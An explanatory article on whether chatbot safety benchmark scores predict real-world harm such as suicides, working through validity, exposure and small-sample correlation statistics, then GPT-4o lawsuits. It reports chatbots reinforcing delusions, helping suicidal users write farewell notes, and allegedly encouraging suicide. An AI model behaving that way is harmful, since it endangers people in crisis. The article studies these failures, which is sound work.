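# Predicting real-world harm from chatbot benchmark scores

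## What it means for a benchmark score to predict harm

Chatbot safety benchmarks test how chatbots respond to risky conversations, such as one with a person who is thinking about suicide. Each benchmark has a fixed set of test prompts or simulated conversations, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. Every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it releases a model, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), and regulators have begun to rely on them. Over the same period, OpenAI, Google and others have faced lawsuits over people who killed themselves after discussing suicide with a chatbot, according to *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026). Such a death is a harm outcome, meaning something bad that happens to a person, as distinct from a bad reply.

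Suppose someone compares the safety scores of five chatbots with the number of deaths that lawsuits or news reports have linked to each one, and finds that the chatbot with the worst score has the most deaths. What can they conclude from this?

If the chatbot with the worst benchmark score is also linked to the most deaths, that is some evidence that the score predicts harm, but it is weaker than it looks. Among five chatbots, the worst scorer would have the most deaths one time in five by luck, even if the scores had nothing to do with the deaths. Popularity could also explain the pattern, since a chatbot with fifty times the users will tend to have more deaths linked to it even if its replies are no worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how a system behaves in the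 real world.

### How researchers build and score a benchmark

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for suicide risk developed at the mental-health company Spring Health. It uses 100 personas, short descriptions of invented users. Thirty each are at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and ten are at no risk, as a control group. The personas also differ in age, isolation, recent troubles and how openly they talk about suicidal thoughts. A language model plays each persona in two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot under test.

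A second language model, the judge model, then grades the conversations. It works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, about whether the chatbot did something harmful or left out something important. The questions cover five dimensions:

- noticing the risk
- asking about it
- guiding the person to human help
- being supportive
- keeping to the limits of what an AI should do

Within each dimension, the most serious questions come first, and the first "yes" determines the rating, which ranges from "best practice" to "high potential for harm". Each persona has two conversations with the chatbot, and each conversation is graded twice, which gives about 2,000 data points per chatbot. Belli and colleagues summarize these in a table of 20 numbers but don't combine them into a single score, because they distrust such scores.

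*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that HELM Safety, a widely used evaluation, averages five benchmarks into one number that people commonly read as "safety". When results are averaged, a chatbot that always spots the risk but never mentions a crisis line can get the same score as one that does each half of the time. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that it is rarely clear what such figures are a percentage of, for whom, or under which conditions.

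Some benchmarks use fixed user messages rather than a simulated user who reacts. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) sent the same 30 messages, in the same order, to fifteen models. This makes the models easy to compare, but the imaginary user carries on in the same way whatever the chatbot replies. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replay real transcripts from people who reported psychological harm, and a judge model grades the next reply. The user's words are real, but the earlier replies come from whichever chatbot the person was using at the time.

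*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an earlier version of VERA-MH against six clinicians, three of whom rated each of 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judge model agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The agreement was good, but the four judge models tested missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that clinicians had put at "high potential for harm". Clinicians found the simulated users' writing only "somewhat realistic", and the users were as open or as guarded as instructed in just 36.5% of ratings. Simulated patients also seem too alike. In *The Average Patient* (2026), real people's answers to depression and anxiety questionnaires were roughly two to four times as varied as those of simulated patients.

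Most of these checks concern construct validity, which is whether a score reflects the property it is named after. A maths exam of long word problems has poor construct validity if it mostly measures how well children read. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed it to study things like personality, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes as impossible to verify directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that people care whether a system can do mathematics, not how well it does on a particular maths benchmark.

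A score has predictive validity if it forecasts an outcome that someone measures separately and later. A driving test has predictive validity, for example, if the people who do well go on to have fewer crashes. A test can be perfectly consistent and still lack predictive validity. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) treats reliable scoring as a necessary condition and leaves open the separate question of whether the scores track harm. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet know whether VERA-MH results carry over to real conversations and to what happens to users.

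### The chain from score to harm

Several things have to happen between a bad reply in a test and a recorded death. The chatbot has to give similar replies in the product people use, vulnerable people have to receive them, the replies have to change what happens to one of those people, and somebody has to record the harm and connect it to the chatbot. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes validity as eroding along "proxy chains", in which one stand-in replaces another until the score is some distance from what people care about.

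**From the test to the product.** Most testers reach a model through its API, a programming interface that leaves out the consumer app, but people use the model together with its instructions, filters, memory and interface. VERA-MH, for instance, ignores pop-ups and handovers to human staff, and starts every conversation with no memory of earlier ones. For a score to apply to the product, the product has to behave much like the bare model, or the difference has to at least be about the same for every chatbot, so that their ranking stays the same. Neither is safe to assume. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tested how chatbots handle delusional users, found large differences between the API and the chat interface. It also notes that one underlying model can come with different training, standing instructions, tools and safety filters.

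Test conversations are also shorter than many of the real ones that lead to harm. Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. A 30-turn test can predict such cases only if the chatbots that do badly early in a conversation are also the ones that do badly later.

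**From the product to vulnerable people.** Exposure is how much opportunity for harm there was, such as the number of users or of crisis conversations. Yu and colleagues show how much it matters with a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. They combined the share of inadequate replies with estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot, how often, and how severe the situations are. For suicide attempts that result in injury, the estimates came out like this:

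| Model | Replies rated below "good" | Assumed share of users | Estimated burden (Claude = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.5% | 59% | 14 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.7% | 10% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% | 3% | 1 |

GPT and Claude have the same score, but their estimated burdens differ fourteenfold. Gemini has the best score but seven times Claude's estimated burden. These estimates use rough usage figures and no injury counts, but the same arithmetic would apply to real counts. Comparing harm across chatbots therefore requires either similar exposure or dividing each chatbot's harm by its exposure.

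Exposure that is unrelated to the score only makes any link between score and harm harder to detect. It's worse if exposure and score are correlated, because exposure is then a confounder, a third factor that influences the outcome and is also tied to the score, so that score and outcome move together without one causing the other. Fires that draw more fire engines do more damage, but the size of the fire explains both. Similarly, a companion app might attract unusually lonely users and also have a warm, agreeable manner that lowers its benchmark score. Its users could then have more crises than users of other chatbots even if the manner did them no harm.

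A benchmark score can predict harm only if the replies that a judge model marks down are the ones that make things worse for people. Morrin and colleagues, several of them psychiatrists, doubt that a transcript can show whether they are. Two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and sometimes the patients at highest risk say the least. People can also deteriorate without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe, because they use it compulsively, lose sleep or withdraw from others. Conversely, many bad replies go to people who would never have acted on them, and some of the people who died would have died whatever the chatbot wrote.

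A death is counted only if someone finds the conversations and reports them. Comparing benchmark scores with recorded harms therefore requires that harms have a similar chance of discovery whichever chatbot was involved, but a famous product probably attracts more reporters and lawyers than an obscure one. The record of harms also has to be independent of the benchmark. For example, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, but it describes a study in which researchers tested five chatbots on simulated psychosis. Counting that entry as a harm outcome would mean comparing benchmark scores with the results of another test.

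### Few items and few systems

People often object that a comparison like the one with five chatbots rests on a small sample. This objection can mean two things, each with a different remedy.

If a benchmark has few items, each chatbot's score is uncertain. On a test of 520 prompts, a chatbot that fails one prompt in 200 would still pass all 520 about 7% of the time. OpenAI has reported that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent while talking to ChatGPT. At the same failure rate, about 6,000 of them would get a bad reply. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares such clean results with early drug approvals, when regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Adding items reduces the uncertainty, as long as they aren't near-copies of one another.

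Having few systems to compare is a harder problem, because it leaves the relation between score and harm uncertain even when every score is exact. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 types of user and ran each type three times against nine chatbots, which produced 810 conversations and more than 90,000 ratings. That is a rich dataset for studying how chatbots respond, but it would be a sample of only nine for testing whether scores predict deaths, since deaths can be counted only for a whole chatbot, not for a simulated conversation. The sample would arguably be even smaller, because the chatbots come from five companies and models from one company tend to resemble each other. Running more conversations with the same nine chatbots would make their scores more exact but add almost no evidence on whether those scores predict deaths.

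Researchers usually summarize such a relation with the correlation coefficient, r, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit have an r of exactly 1. Outdoor temperature and a household's heating bill have an r well below zero, because the bill falls as the weather warms. When r is calculated from only a few systems, it can be far from the true value. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between two kinds of safety test, over at most 22 systems, with an uncertainty interval from 0.17 to 0.97, which is compatible with anything from a weak link to a nearly perfect one.

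### Ranking, forecasting and reducing harm

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that validity depends on the claim a score is supposed to support, and that broader claims need stronger evidence. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) takes up this point. "The benchmark predicts harm" can express at least three different claims.

The weakest claim is that chatbots with worse scores do more harm. The most useful ranking is usually by harm per user or per crisis conversation, since a parent choosing a chatbot would want to know this. A ranking can stay correct despite considerable distortion along the chain from score to harm, provided the distortion is similar for every system.

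Forecasting the amount of harm takes more than a high correlation between scores and harm. A regulator setting a pass mark needs to know roughly how many deaths per million users go with a given score, and needs this to stay true for next year's models. The correlation coefficient r doesn't provide this, because it stays the same if every death count is multiplied by ten. Yu and colleagues also note that halving a toxicity score need not halve people's exposure to harm, because nobody has established how much harm a point on the scale represents.

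The strongest claim is that improving the score reduces harm. This causal claim can be false even where the ranking is right, just as sending fewer fire engines would not make fires less destructive. Developers can also raise a score while leaving much of the danger in place. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in crisis. Axios reported its finding that newer models increasingly urge a user to seek help and supply the harmful material in the same reply. This is an improvement, since older models more often gave the material alone, but a benchmark that awards points for mentioning a crisis line would overstate it. Weilnhammer and colleagues also found trade-offs, and suggest that reducing one kind of risk can make another worse.

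Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, treat such cases as examples of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The only direct test is to change a chatbot's replies, keep its users and everything else as constant as possible, and see whether fewer people come to harm. Comparing five existing chatbots is not a direct test because it doesn't change any chatbot's replies.

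## A correlation across five chatbots, worked through

In this invented example, five chatbots take a suicide-risk benchmark, and someone counts the incidents that lawsuits and news reports have linked to each one.

| Chatbot | Items failed | Incidents | Users (millions) | Incidents per million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |
| B | 30% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 40% | 3 | 100 | 0.03 |
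| D | 60% | 2 | 50 | 0.04 |
| E | 80% | 9 | 900 | 0.01 |

Chatbot E has the worst score and the most incidents, while A and B, the two best scorers, have one incident between them. On a chart, the scores would seem to predict the incidents quite well. The example treats the incident counts as complete, but real counts are not.

### Calculating the correlation

The correlation coefficient r compares how far scores and incidents vary together with how far each varies on its own:

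$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here x is a chatbot's failure rate, y is its number of incidents, and the bars mark averages, which are 46% and 3. Chatbot E is 34 points above the average failure rate and 6 incidents above the average count, so it adds 34 × 6 = 204 to the top of the fraction. A adds 52, B adds 48, C adds nothing and D subtracts 14, for a total of 290. The squared differences from the averages add up to 2,320 for the failure rates and 50 for the incidents. So r = 290 / √(2,320 × 50) = 0.85.

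Could luck alone produce such a high number? The p-value is the probability of getting an r at least this far from zero if scores and incidents were unrelated. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" if p is below 0.05. The usual test first converts r into a quantity called t, where n is the number of chatbots:

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}} = 0.85 \times \sqrt{\frac{3}{0.275}} = 2.81$$

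With five chatbots, a t of 2.81 gives p = 0.07, just above the threshold. The test assumes roughly bell-shaped data, which these incident counts aren't, but a check without that assumption gives a similar answer. There are 120 ways to assign the five incident counts to the five chatbots, and in 7 of them r is at least as far from zero as 0.85, so p = 7/120 = 0.06.

The p-value leaves open how strong the true correlation might be, meaning the correlation among a very large number of comparable chatbots. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of values that fit the data. The standard method uses Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 and -1 so that the error has about the same size everywhere:

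$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

An r of 0.85 becomes z = 1.26, with a standard error of 1/√2 = 0.71. The range within 1.96 standard errors of z is -0.12 to 2.65, which converts back to correlations of -0.12 to 0.99. The data from the five chatbots are therefore compatible with an almost perfect relation between score and incidents, no relation, or a slightly reversed one.

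A p-value of 0.07 doesn't show that the benchmark fails to predict incidents. In *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing*, Berner and Amrhein (2022) looked at 41 papers in evolutionary biology that described a non-significant result in words, and found that 26 wrongly claimed there was no effect. Berner and Amrhein recommend discussing the whole interval instead, because every value inside it is reasonably compatible with the data and those near the middle usually fit best.

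### The influence of one chatbot

Chatbot E contributes 204 of the 290 in the numerator. Without it, r falls to 0.53, p rises to 0.47 and the interval runs from -0.88 to 0.99. Removing A, B or C instead barely changes r, which stays between 0.83 and 0.87. E has high leverage, meaning that its score is so far from the others that it can tilt the whole line.

A single model can drive a result in larger samples too. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 language models tend to get right or wrong together. Apart from some models being better than others overall, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. Removing one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, left only a smaller effect.

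None of this justifies excluding E, which may well be the most informative of the five chatbots because it is the only one with a really bad score. But without another chatbot near 80%, we can't tell whether E is typical of bad scorers or unusual in some other way.

### Dividing by the number of users

E is unusually popular. It has 900 million users, while the next most popular chatbot has 100 million. If all five chatbots caused incidents at the same rate per user, E would have about 12 of the 15 incidents, but it has 9. The number of users has a correlation of 0.97 with the number of incidents, so it predicts incidents better than the benchmark does.

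Dividing incidents by users lowers r from 0.85 to 0.13, with an interval from -0.85 to 0.91. E now has the second-lowest rate, after B, which has no incidents.

The new figure is also fragile. B has so few users that a single incident would move it from the lowest rate to the highest, 0.05 per million, and change r from 0.13 to -0.39. Poisson regression handles this better because it uses the counts themselves and gives more weight to chatbots with more users, but the estimate would still rest on only five chatbots.

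### Using ranks

One way to keep E's nine incidents from dominating is to replace every number with its rank. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, does this:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here d is the difference between a chatbot's rank on the benchmark and its rank for incidents. Chatbots A to E have benchmark ranks 1 to 5 and incident ranks 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. The two ranks differ by one place for four of the chatbots, so the squared differences add up to 4, and ρ = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8.

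Of the 120 possible orders of five chatbots, 8 match the benchmark order at least this well and another 8 are at least this close to its exact reverse, so the p-value is 16/120 = 0.13. The rank correlation between the benchmark score and incidents per user is just 0.2.

With only four chatbots, no ranking can be statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Four chatbots have 24 possible orders, and two of them, the perfect match and the perfect reversal, give the strongest possible correlation. Even a perfect ranking therefore gives p = 2/24 = 0.083. With five chatbots, a perfect ranking gives p = 0.017, but swapping two neighbours raises p to 0.083.

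Researchers do calculate rank correlations from so few systems. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares the ranking of five models in its own test of multi-turn conversation with their rankings on four other evaluations. The agreement, measured with Kendall's tau, a similar coefficient, ranges from 0.00 to 0.60. The paper calls these values "descriptive rather than significant", which is right because, with five models, a tau at least as far from zero as 0.60 would occur by chance 23% of the time.

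### How many chatbots would be enough

For ordinary correlations, the smallest r that gives p below 0.05 depends only on the number of chatbots:

| Number of chatbots | Smallest significant r |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.878 |
| 6 | 0.811 |
| 10 | 0.632 |
| 20 | 0.444 |

These figures come from rearranging the formula for t to solve for r. If t* is the value of t at which p equals 0.05, the smallest significant r is t*/√(t*² + n - 2). For five chatbots, t* is 3.18, so the smallest significant r is 0.878.

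Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, which would make the benchmark quite useful. How many chatbots would a study need to have a good chance of detecting it? Researchers call this chance the power of a study and usually aim for 80%. On Fisher's z scale, the true value has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero for a typical result to sit right at the threshold, and another 0.84 for 80% of results to land beyond it. The standard error is 1/√(n - 3), so:

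$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z_{\text{true}}}\right)^2$$

A true correlation of 0.5 has a z of 0.549, which gives 3 + 26 = 29 chatbots. A correlation of 0.7 needs about 14, and one of 0.3 needs about 85. For a true correlation of 0.25, the approximation gives 123, close to the figure of about 125 that Bertoldo, Zandonella Callegher and Altoè (2022) got by simulation in *Designing Studies and Evaluating Research Results*.

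With only five chatbots and a true correlation of 0.5, the power is about 13%, so a study like this would miss a useful benchmark about seven times out of eight. It would be hard to find 29 widely used chatbots with separate incident records, let alone 85.

Measuring a correlation accurately takes more data than detecting it. Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, recalculated the correlation between two personality scales each time another person completed an online study. It was 0.69 after 20 people and 0.26 after 274. They then simulated many such sequences and found that correlations of the size typical in psychology need around 250 people before they stop moving by more than about 0.1. Strong correlations settle sooner: for a true value of 0.7, 65 people were enough in 80% of the simulations.

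Because of a misplaced parenthesis, their code measured the 0.1 in plain correlation units when they had intended to use Fisher's scale. The corrected code, nicebread's *corEvol*, gives a sample size of about 260 for every true correlation on Fisher's scale. It also reproduces the original figures in plain units, the units recommended in the paper's correction. On either scale, five chatbots are far too few, and the simulations started at a sample size of 20.

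People who compare benchmarks face the same problem, though they have many more models. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 40 benchmarks and found that the agreement between two of them could range from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were compared. They advise using at least ten models, preferably more, and picking them at random. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) follows this advice with fifteen models, and puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when there is no real relation. With an error that large, researchers can tell strong agreement from none, but not much more. The formula for the standard error with n models is 1/√(n - 1), which gives 0.5 for five models.

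Adding more models doesn't help if they are poorly chosen, because a correlation can change sign depending on which models are included. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a correlation of -0.64 between a maths benchmark and a reasoning benchmark among 188 selected models, but about +0.5 across models of widely differing sizes.

### Why significant results from small samples are too high

If the true correlation is 0.5 and many researchers each study five chatbots, their results will scatter widely around 0.5. Only an r of at least 0.878 counts as significant, so every researcher who reports a significant positive correlation will overstate the true one by more than 75%. Those whose estimates are close to 0.5 will either report a nonsignificant result or report nothing.

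Bertoldo and colleagues examine a 2003 brain-imaging study in which 13 people played a virtual ball game and the other players left them out. The study found a correlation of 0.88 between how distressed people felt and activity in a brain region involved in physical pain. Later critics thought that about 0.25 was more plausible for correlations of this kind. If they are right, the study had a 13% chance of a significant result, and such a result would overstate the true correlation by a factor of 2.6 on average. With 13 people, only correlations above 0.55 are significant, so an accurate estimate of 0.25 would not have been significant.

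The exaggeration shrinks slowly as samples grow. In Berner and Amrhein's simulations with a true correlation of 0.45 and a sample of 20, the typical significant result was still 27% too high.

Toffalini and Altoè (2026) argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that exaggeration ratios don't help people design studies or interpret results, although Altoè co-wrote the earlier paper that recommends them. They prefer to test whether an effect exceeds the smallest size that would matter. Calculating an exaggeration ratio requires a guess at the true correlation, and nobody has a good one for chatbots and harm. But whatever the true correlation is, the observed one must reach 0.878 to be significant with five chatbots, so a significant result will probably shrink when someone adds more chatbots.

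### Noise in the scores and in the counts

So far the example has treated the failure rates as exact. Suppose the benchmark has 30 items, so that A's 20% means 6 failures. The Wilson interval gives the range of underlying failure rates that fit this result. With p for the observed rate and m for the number of items:

$$\frac{p + \frac{1.96^2}{2m} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m} + \frac{1.96^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \frac{1.96^2}{m}}$$

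Chatbot A failed 6 of 30 items, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9.5% to 37% for its failure rate. B failed 9, which gives 17% to 48%. A scored better than B on the benchmark, but 30 items are too few to distinguish them reliably.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 - p)/m), which comes from the central limit theorem and works well for large samples but is unreliable for small ones. For a chatbot with no failures in 30 items, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the chatbot could never fail, while Wilson's method gives 0% to 11%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations to see how often the intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 items, the simple formula's "95%" intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals,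 which are just as easy to calculate.

Wilson's interval can also be too narrow. It assumes that the conversations are independent, which they aren't if the 30 conversations come from 15 invented users with two each. Buran and Čadek add in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated runs of an evaluation often vary more than this kind of formula predicts, especially when the model works as an agent.

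The incident counts are noisy too, even if nobody misses a case. If incidents happen independently at a steady underlying rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. Chatbot C's 3 incidents would then fit an expected number from 0.6 to 8.8. If the expected number were 0.6, the chance of 3 or more incidents would be only 2.5%, as would the chance of 3 or fewer if it were 8.8. B's zero incidents fit an expected number of up to 3.7, or 0.18 per million users, which is almost ten times the highest rate that fits E's record. B may look like the safest chatbot only because it has few users.

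Noise of this kind tends to pull correlations towards zero. Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of scores} \times \text{reliability of counts}}$$

Reliability is the share of the variance between chatbots that would show up again if the measurements were repeated. The five failure rates have a variance of 580, and with 30 items about 67 of that is noise, so their reliability is 1 - 67/580 = 0.88. The incident counts have a variance of 12.5. For Poisson counts the noise variance equals the mean, here 3, so their reliability is 1 - 3/12.5 = 0.76. The square root of 0.88 × 0.76 is 0.82.

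A true correlation of 0.7 would therefore show up as about 0.57 on average. A study would need about 22 chatbots, rather than 14, to detect it with 80% power. Adding thousands of items to the benchmark would make the scores almost perfectly reliable, but the counts would still be noisy, so even a true correlation of 1 would show up as 0.87.

Running the formula backwards to correct the observed correlation for noise gives 0.85/0.82 = 1.04 in the example, which is impossible because no correlation can be above 1. Li and Ni (2026) had the same problem with real data in *Measured or Real?*. They correlated two measures of how hard images are for a model to learn, separately for each of 100 image classes, and the corrected value was above 1 or below -1 in 70 of them. The reliabilities are themselves estimates, and dividing by an estimate that happens to be close to zero gives a very large result.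 Li and Ni suggest correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero.

The example fails that test for incidents per user. The differences between the five rates in the table are slightly smaller than chance alone would produce, so the estimated reliability is below zero and the formula gives no result.

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that unreliable measurements shrink effects, while selective reporting of small studies inflates them. There's no reason to expect the two to cancel out, so a reported correlation from five chatbots could be too high or too low.

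### Trying many benchmarks and outcomes

A researcher with four benchmarks and five outcomes, such as deaths, lawsuits, hospital admissions, complaints and news reports, can calculate 20 correlations. Suppose none of the benchmarks is related to any of the outcomes. Each correlation still has a 5% chance of being statistically significant. If the 20 tests are independent, the chance that at least one correlation is significant is 1 - 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

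Tests on the same five chatbots overlap, which lowers this figure by an amount that is hard to know. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) study a similar problem, in which a company privately tests many variants of a model and submits the best one to a public ranking. Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 in this way before one release. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants offer as many chances for a lucky score as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. If 20 overlapping correlations were equivalent to only five independent ones, the chance of a false positive would still be 23%.

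The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, p has to be below 0.0025. With five chatbots, that requires an r of about 0.98, and no rank correlation can pass, because even a perfect one has a p of 0.017.

The correction works only if people know how many tests were run, and some are easy to miss, such as repeating the analysis without one chatbot. If the researcher leaves chatbot D out of the example, perhaps because most of its users are businesses, r rises from 0.85 to 0.97 and the result becomes significant (p = 0.03) with only four chatbots. That may be a good reason to exclude D. But if the researcher thought of it after seeing the data, and would have kept D had it fitted the pattern, the p-value understates the probability of getting a correlation this strong by chance.

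Berner and Amrhein checked 48 papers and found an average of 49 significance tests per results section. Only twelve of the papers adjusted for the number of tests. They argue for reporting every analysis, including those that didn't work out. For chatbots and harm, it would help even more to choose the benchmark, the outcome and any exclusions before looking at the incidents.

### Versions of the same chatbot

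Counting each version of a chatbot separately would give more than five data points, but it can make the correlation look more certain than it is. Suppose every chatbot in the table has three versions with identical scores and incident counts. The correlation is still 0.85, but with 15 data points p falls below 0.001, even though the extra rows contain no new information.

Real versions differ somewhat, so they add something. With m versions from each developer, a rough formula for the number of independent data points is:

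$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

Here ρₓ and ρᵧ measure how similar versions from one developer are in their scores and in their incidents, respectively. A value of 0 means they are no more alike than any two chatbots, and 1 means they are identical. If both values are 0.9, 15 versions from five developers provide as much information as 15/2.62, or about 6, independent chatbots. If both are 0.5, they provide as much as 10.

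There is good evidence that related models behave alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar agreement on forecasting questions, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

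If all five chatbots had the same blind spot to the same degree, r wouldn't change, because it depends only on how the chatbots differ. Similarity among only some of them is a bigger problem. Three models from one company might share a low score, a large user base, a legal department and a place in the news, and together they would look like three separate confirmations of a pattern.

Researchers with plenty of models can leave out near-duplicates. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) selects 114 models so that no two have patterns of right and wrong answers that correlate at 0.8 or more. Someone with 15 versions from five developers has too few to filter this strictly, and would do better to average the scores of each developer's versions and treat the sample size as five.

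### What five chatbots can show

Five chatbots provide some evidence. An r of 0.85 is about four times as likely if the true correlation is 0.5 as it is if there is no correlation. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely would now put about 80% on 0.5. It would also be hard to maintain that chatbots with worse scores have far fewer incidents, since the lower end of the interval is -0.12.

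A small sample is most useful for refuting sweeping claims. Suppose a company says that a better benchmark score always means fewer incidents per user. Two chatbots are enough to refute this if one clearly has both the better score and the higher incident rate. D and E seem to be such a pair, because D fails fewer benchmark items but has four times E's incident rate. However, D had only two incidents, and if both chatbots had the same underlying rate, there would still be an 11% chance of D having at least two of their eleven incidents. If D had 200 incidents and E had 900 at the same rates, the difference in rates would be clear, and a few thousand benchmark items would make the difference in scores clear too. Those results would refute the claim even if many other chatbots fitted it.

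An r below 1 isn't enough to refute a perfect relation, because noise alone would lower r to about 0.82 in this example even if the relation were perfect. Refuting a perfect relation also wouldn't show that the benchmark is useless, since a score can predict harm fairly well and still have exceptions. The four-to-one evidence in the benchmark's favour is based on total incidents, unadjusted for the number of users, and E's 900 million users explain its nine incidents at least as well as its score does.

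## Mental-health benchmarks and the lawsuits over GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is the closest real counterpart to chatbot E in the invented example. It does badly on tests with simulated users in crisis, it ran in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used, and bereaved families are suing OpenAI over it. The lawsuits do not by themselves confirm that the tests predict harm.

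### Transluce's evaluation

Transluce published the largest of these tests in August 2026. It covers 77 model variants from eight developers, dating from May 2024 to July 2026. Language models played 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them difficult edge cases, in more than 50,000 conversations. Judge models graded the replies for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with help from more than 30 clinical experts. Transluce says that half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis and that the other half are more exploratory.

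GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in 2% to 36%, and almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Most of the remaining failures occur when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note or a story about suicide. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models are poor at detecting distress behind such requests and help anyway.

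The improvement is large. The lowest figure among the three older models is nearly twice the highest among the newest ones. But Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because the consumer apps no longer offer them. The 69% to 82% range therefore describes GPT-4o without the safeguards, memory and instructions it had in ChatGPT.

### Similar scores, different records

The public records of harm for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 look quite different, though they should be similar if the score determined how much harm a model does.

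The best-known lawsuit over GPT-4o concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot made him psychologically dependent on it and encouraged his suicide (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). A second wrongful-death suit, the Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that GPT-4o collected intimate data about its users' mental states and used it to keep them engaged. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim et al., 2026) mentions a lawsuit alleging that another chatbot, Gemini, drove a man to suicide.

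None of these sources links Opus 4 to such a case. Transluce associates GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 with "tragic cases of suicide and psychosis" but doesn't mention Opus 4 in that context. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 reported cases of psychological harm. Five of them mention ChatGPT, and none mentions Claude or Gemini.

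The absence of reported Claude cases is weak evidence that Opus 4 did less harm. Yu and colleagues used estimates in which ChatGPT has 59% of American teenage users and Claude has 3%. If users of both came to harm at the same rate, we would expect about half a Claude case for every ten reported ChatGPT cases, and the chance of seeing no Claude case would be about 60%. GPT-4o had also been available for a year when Opus 4 came out, so there was more time for harm to occur and for families to sue.

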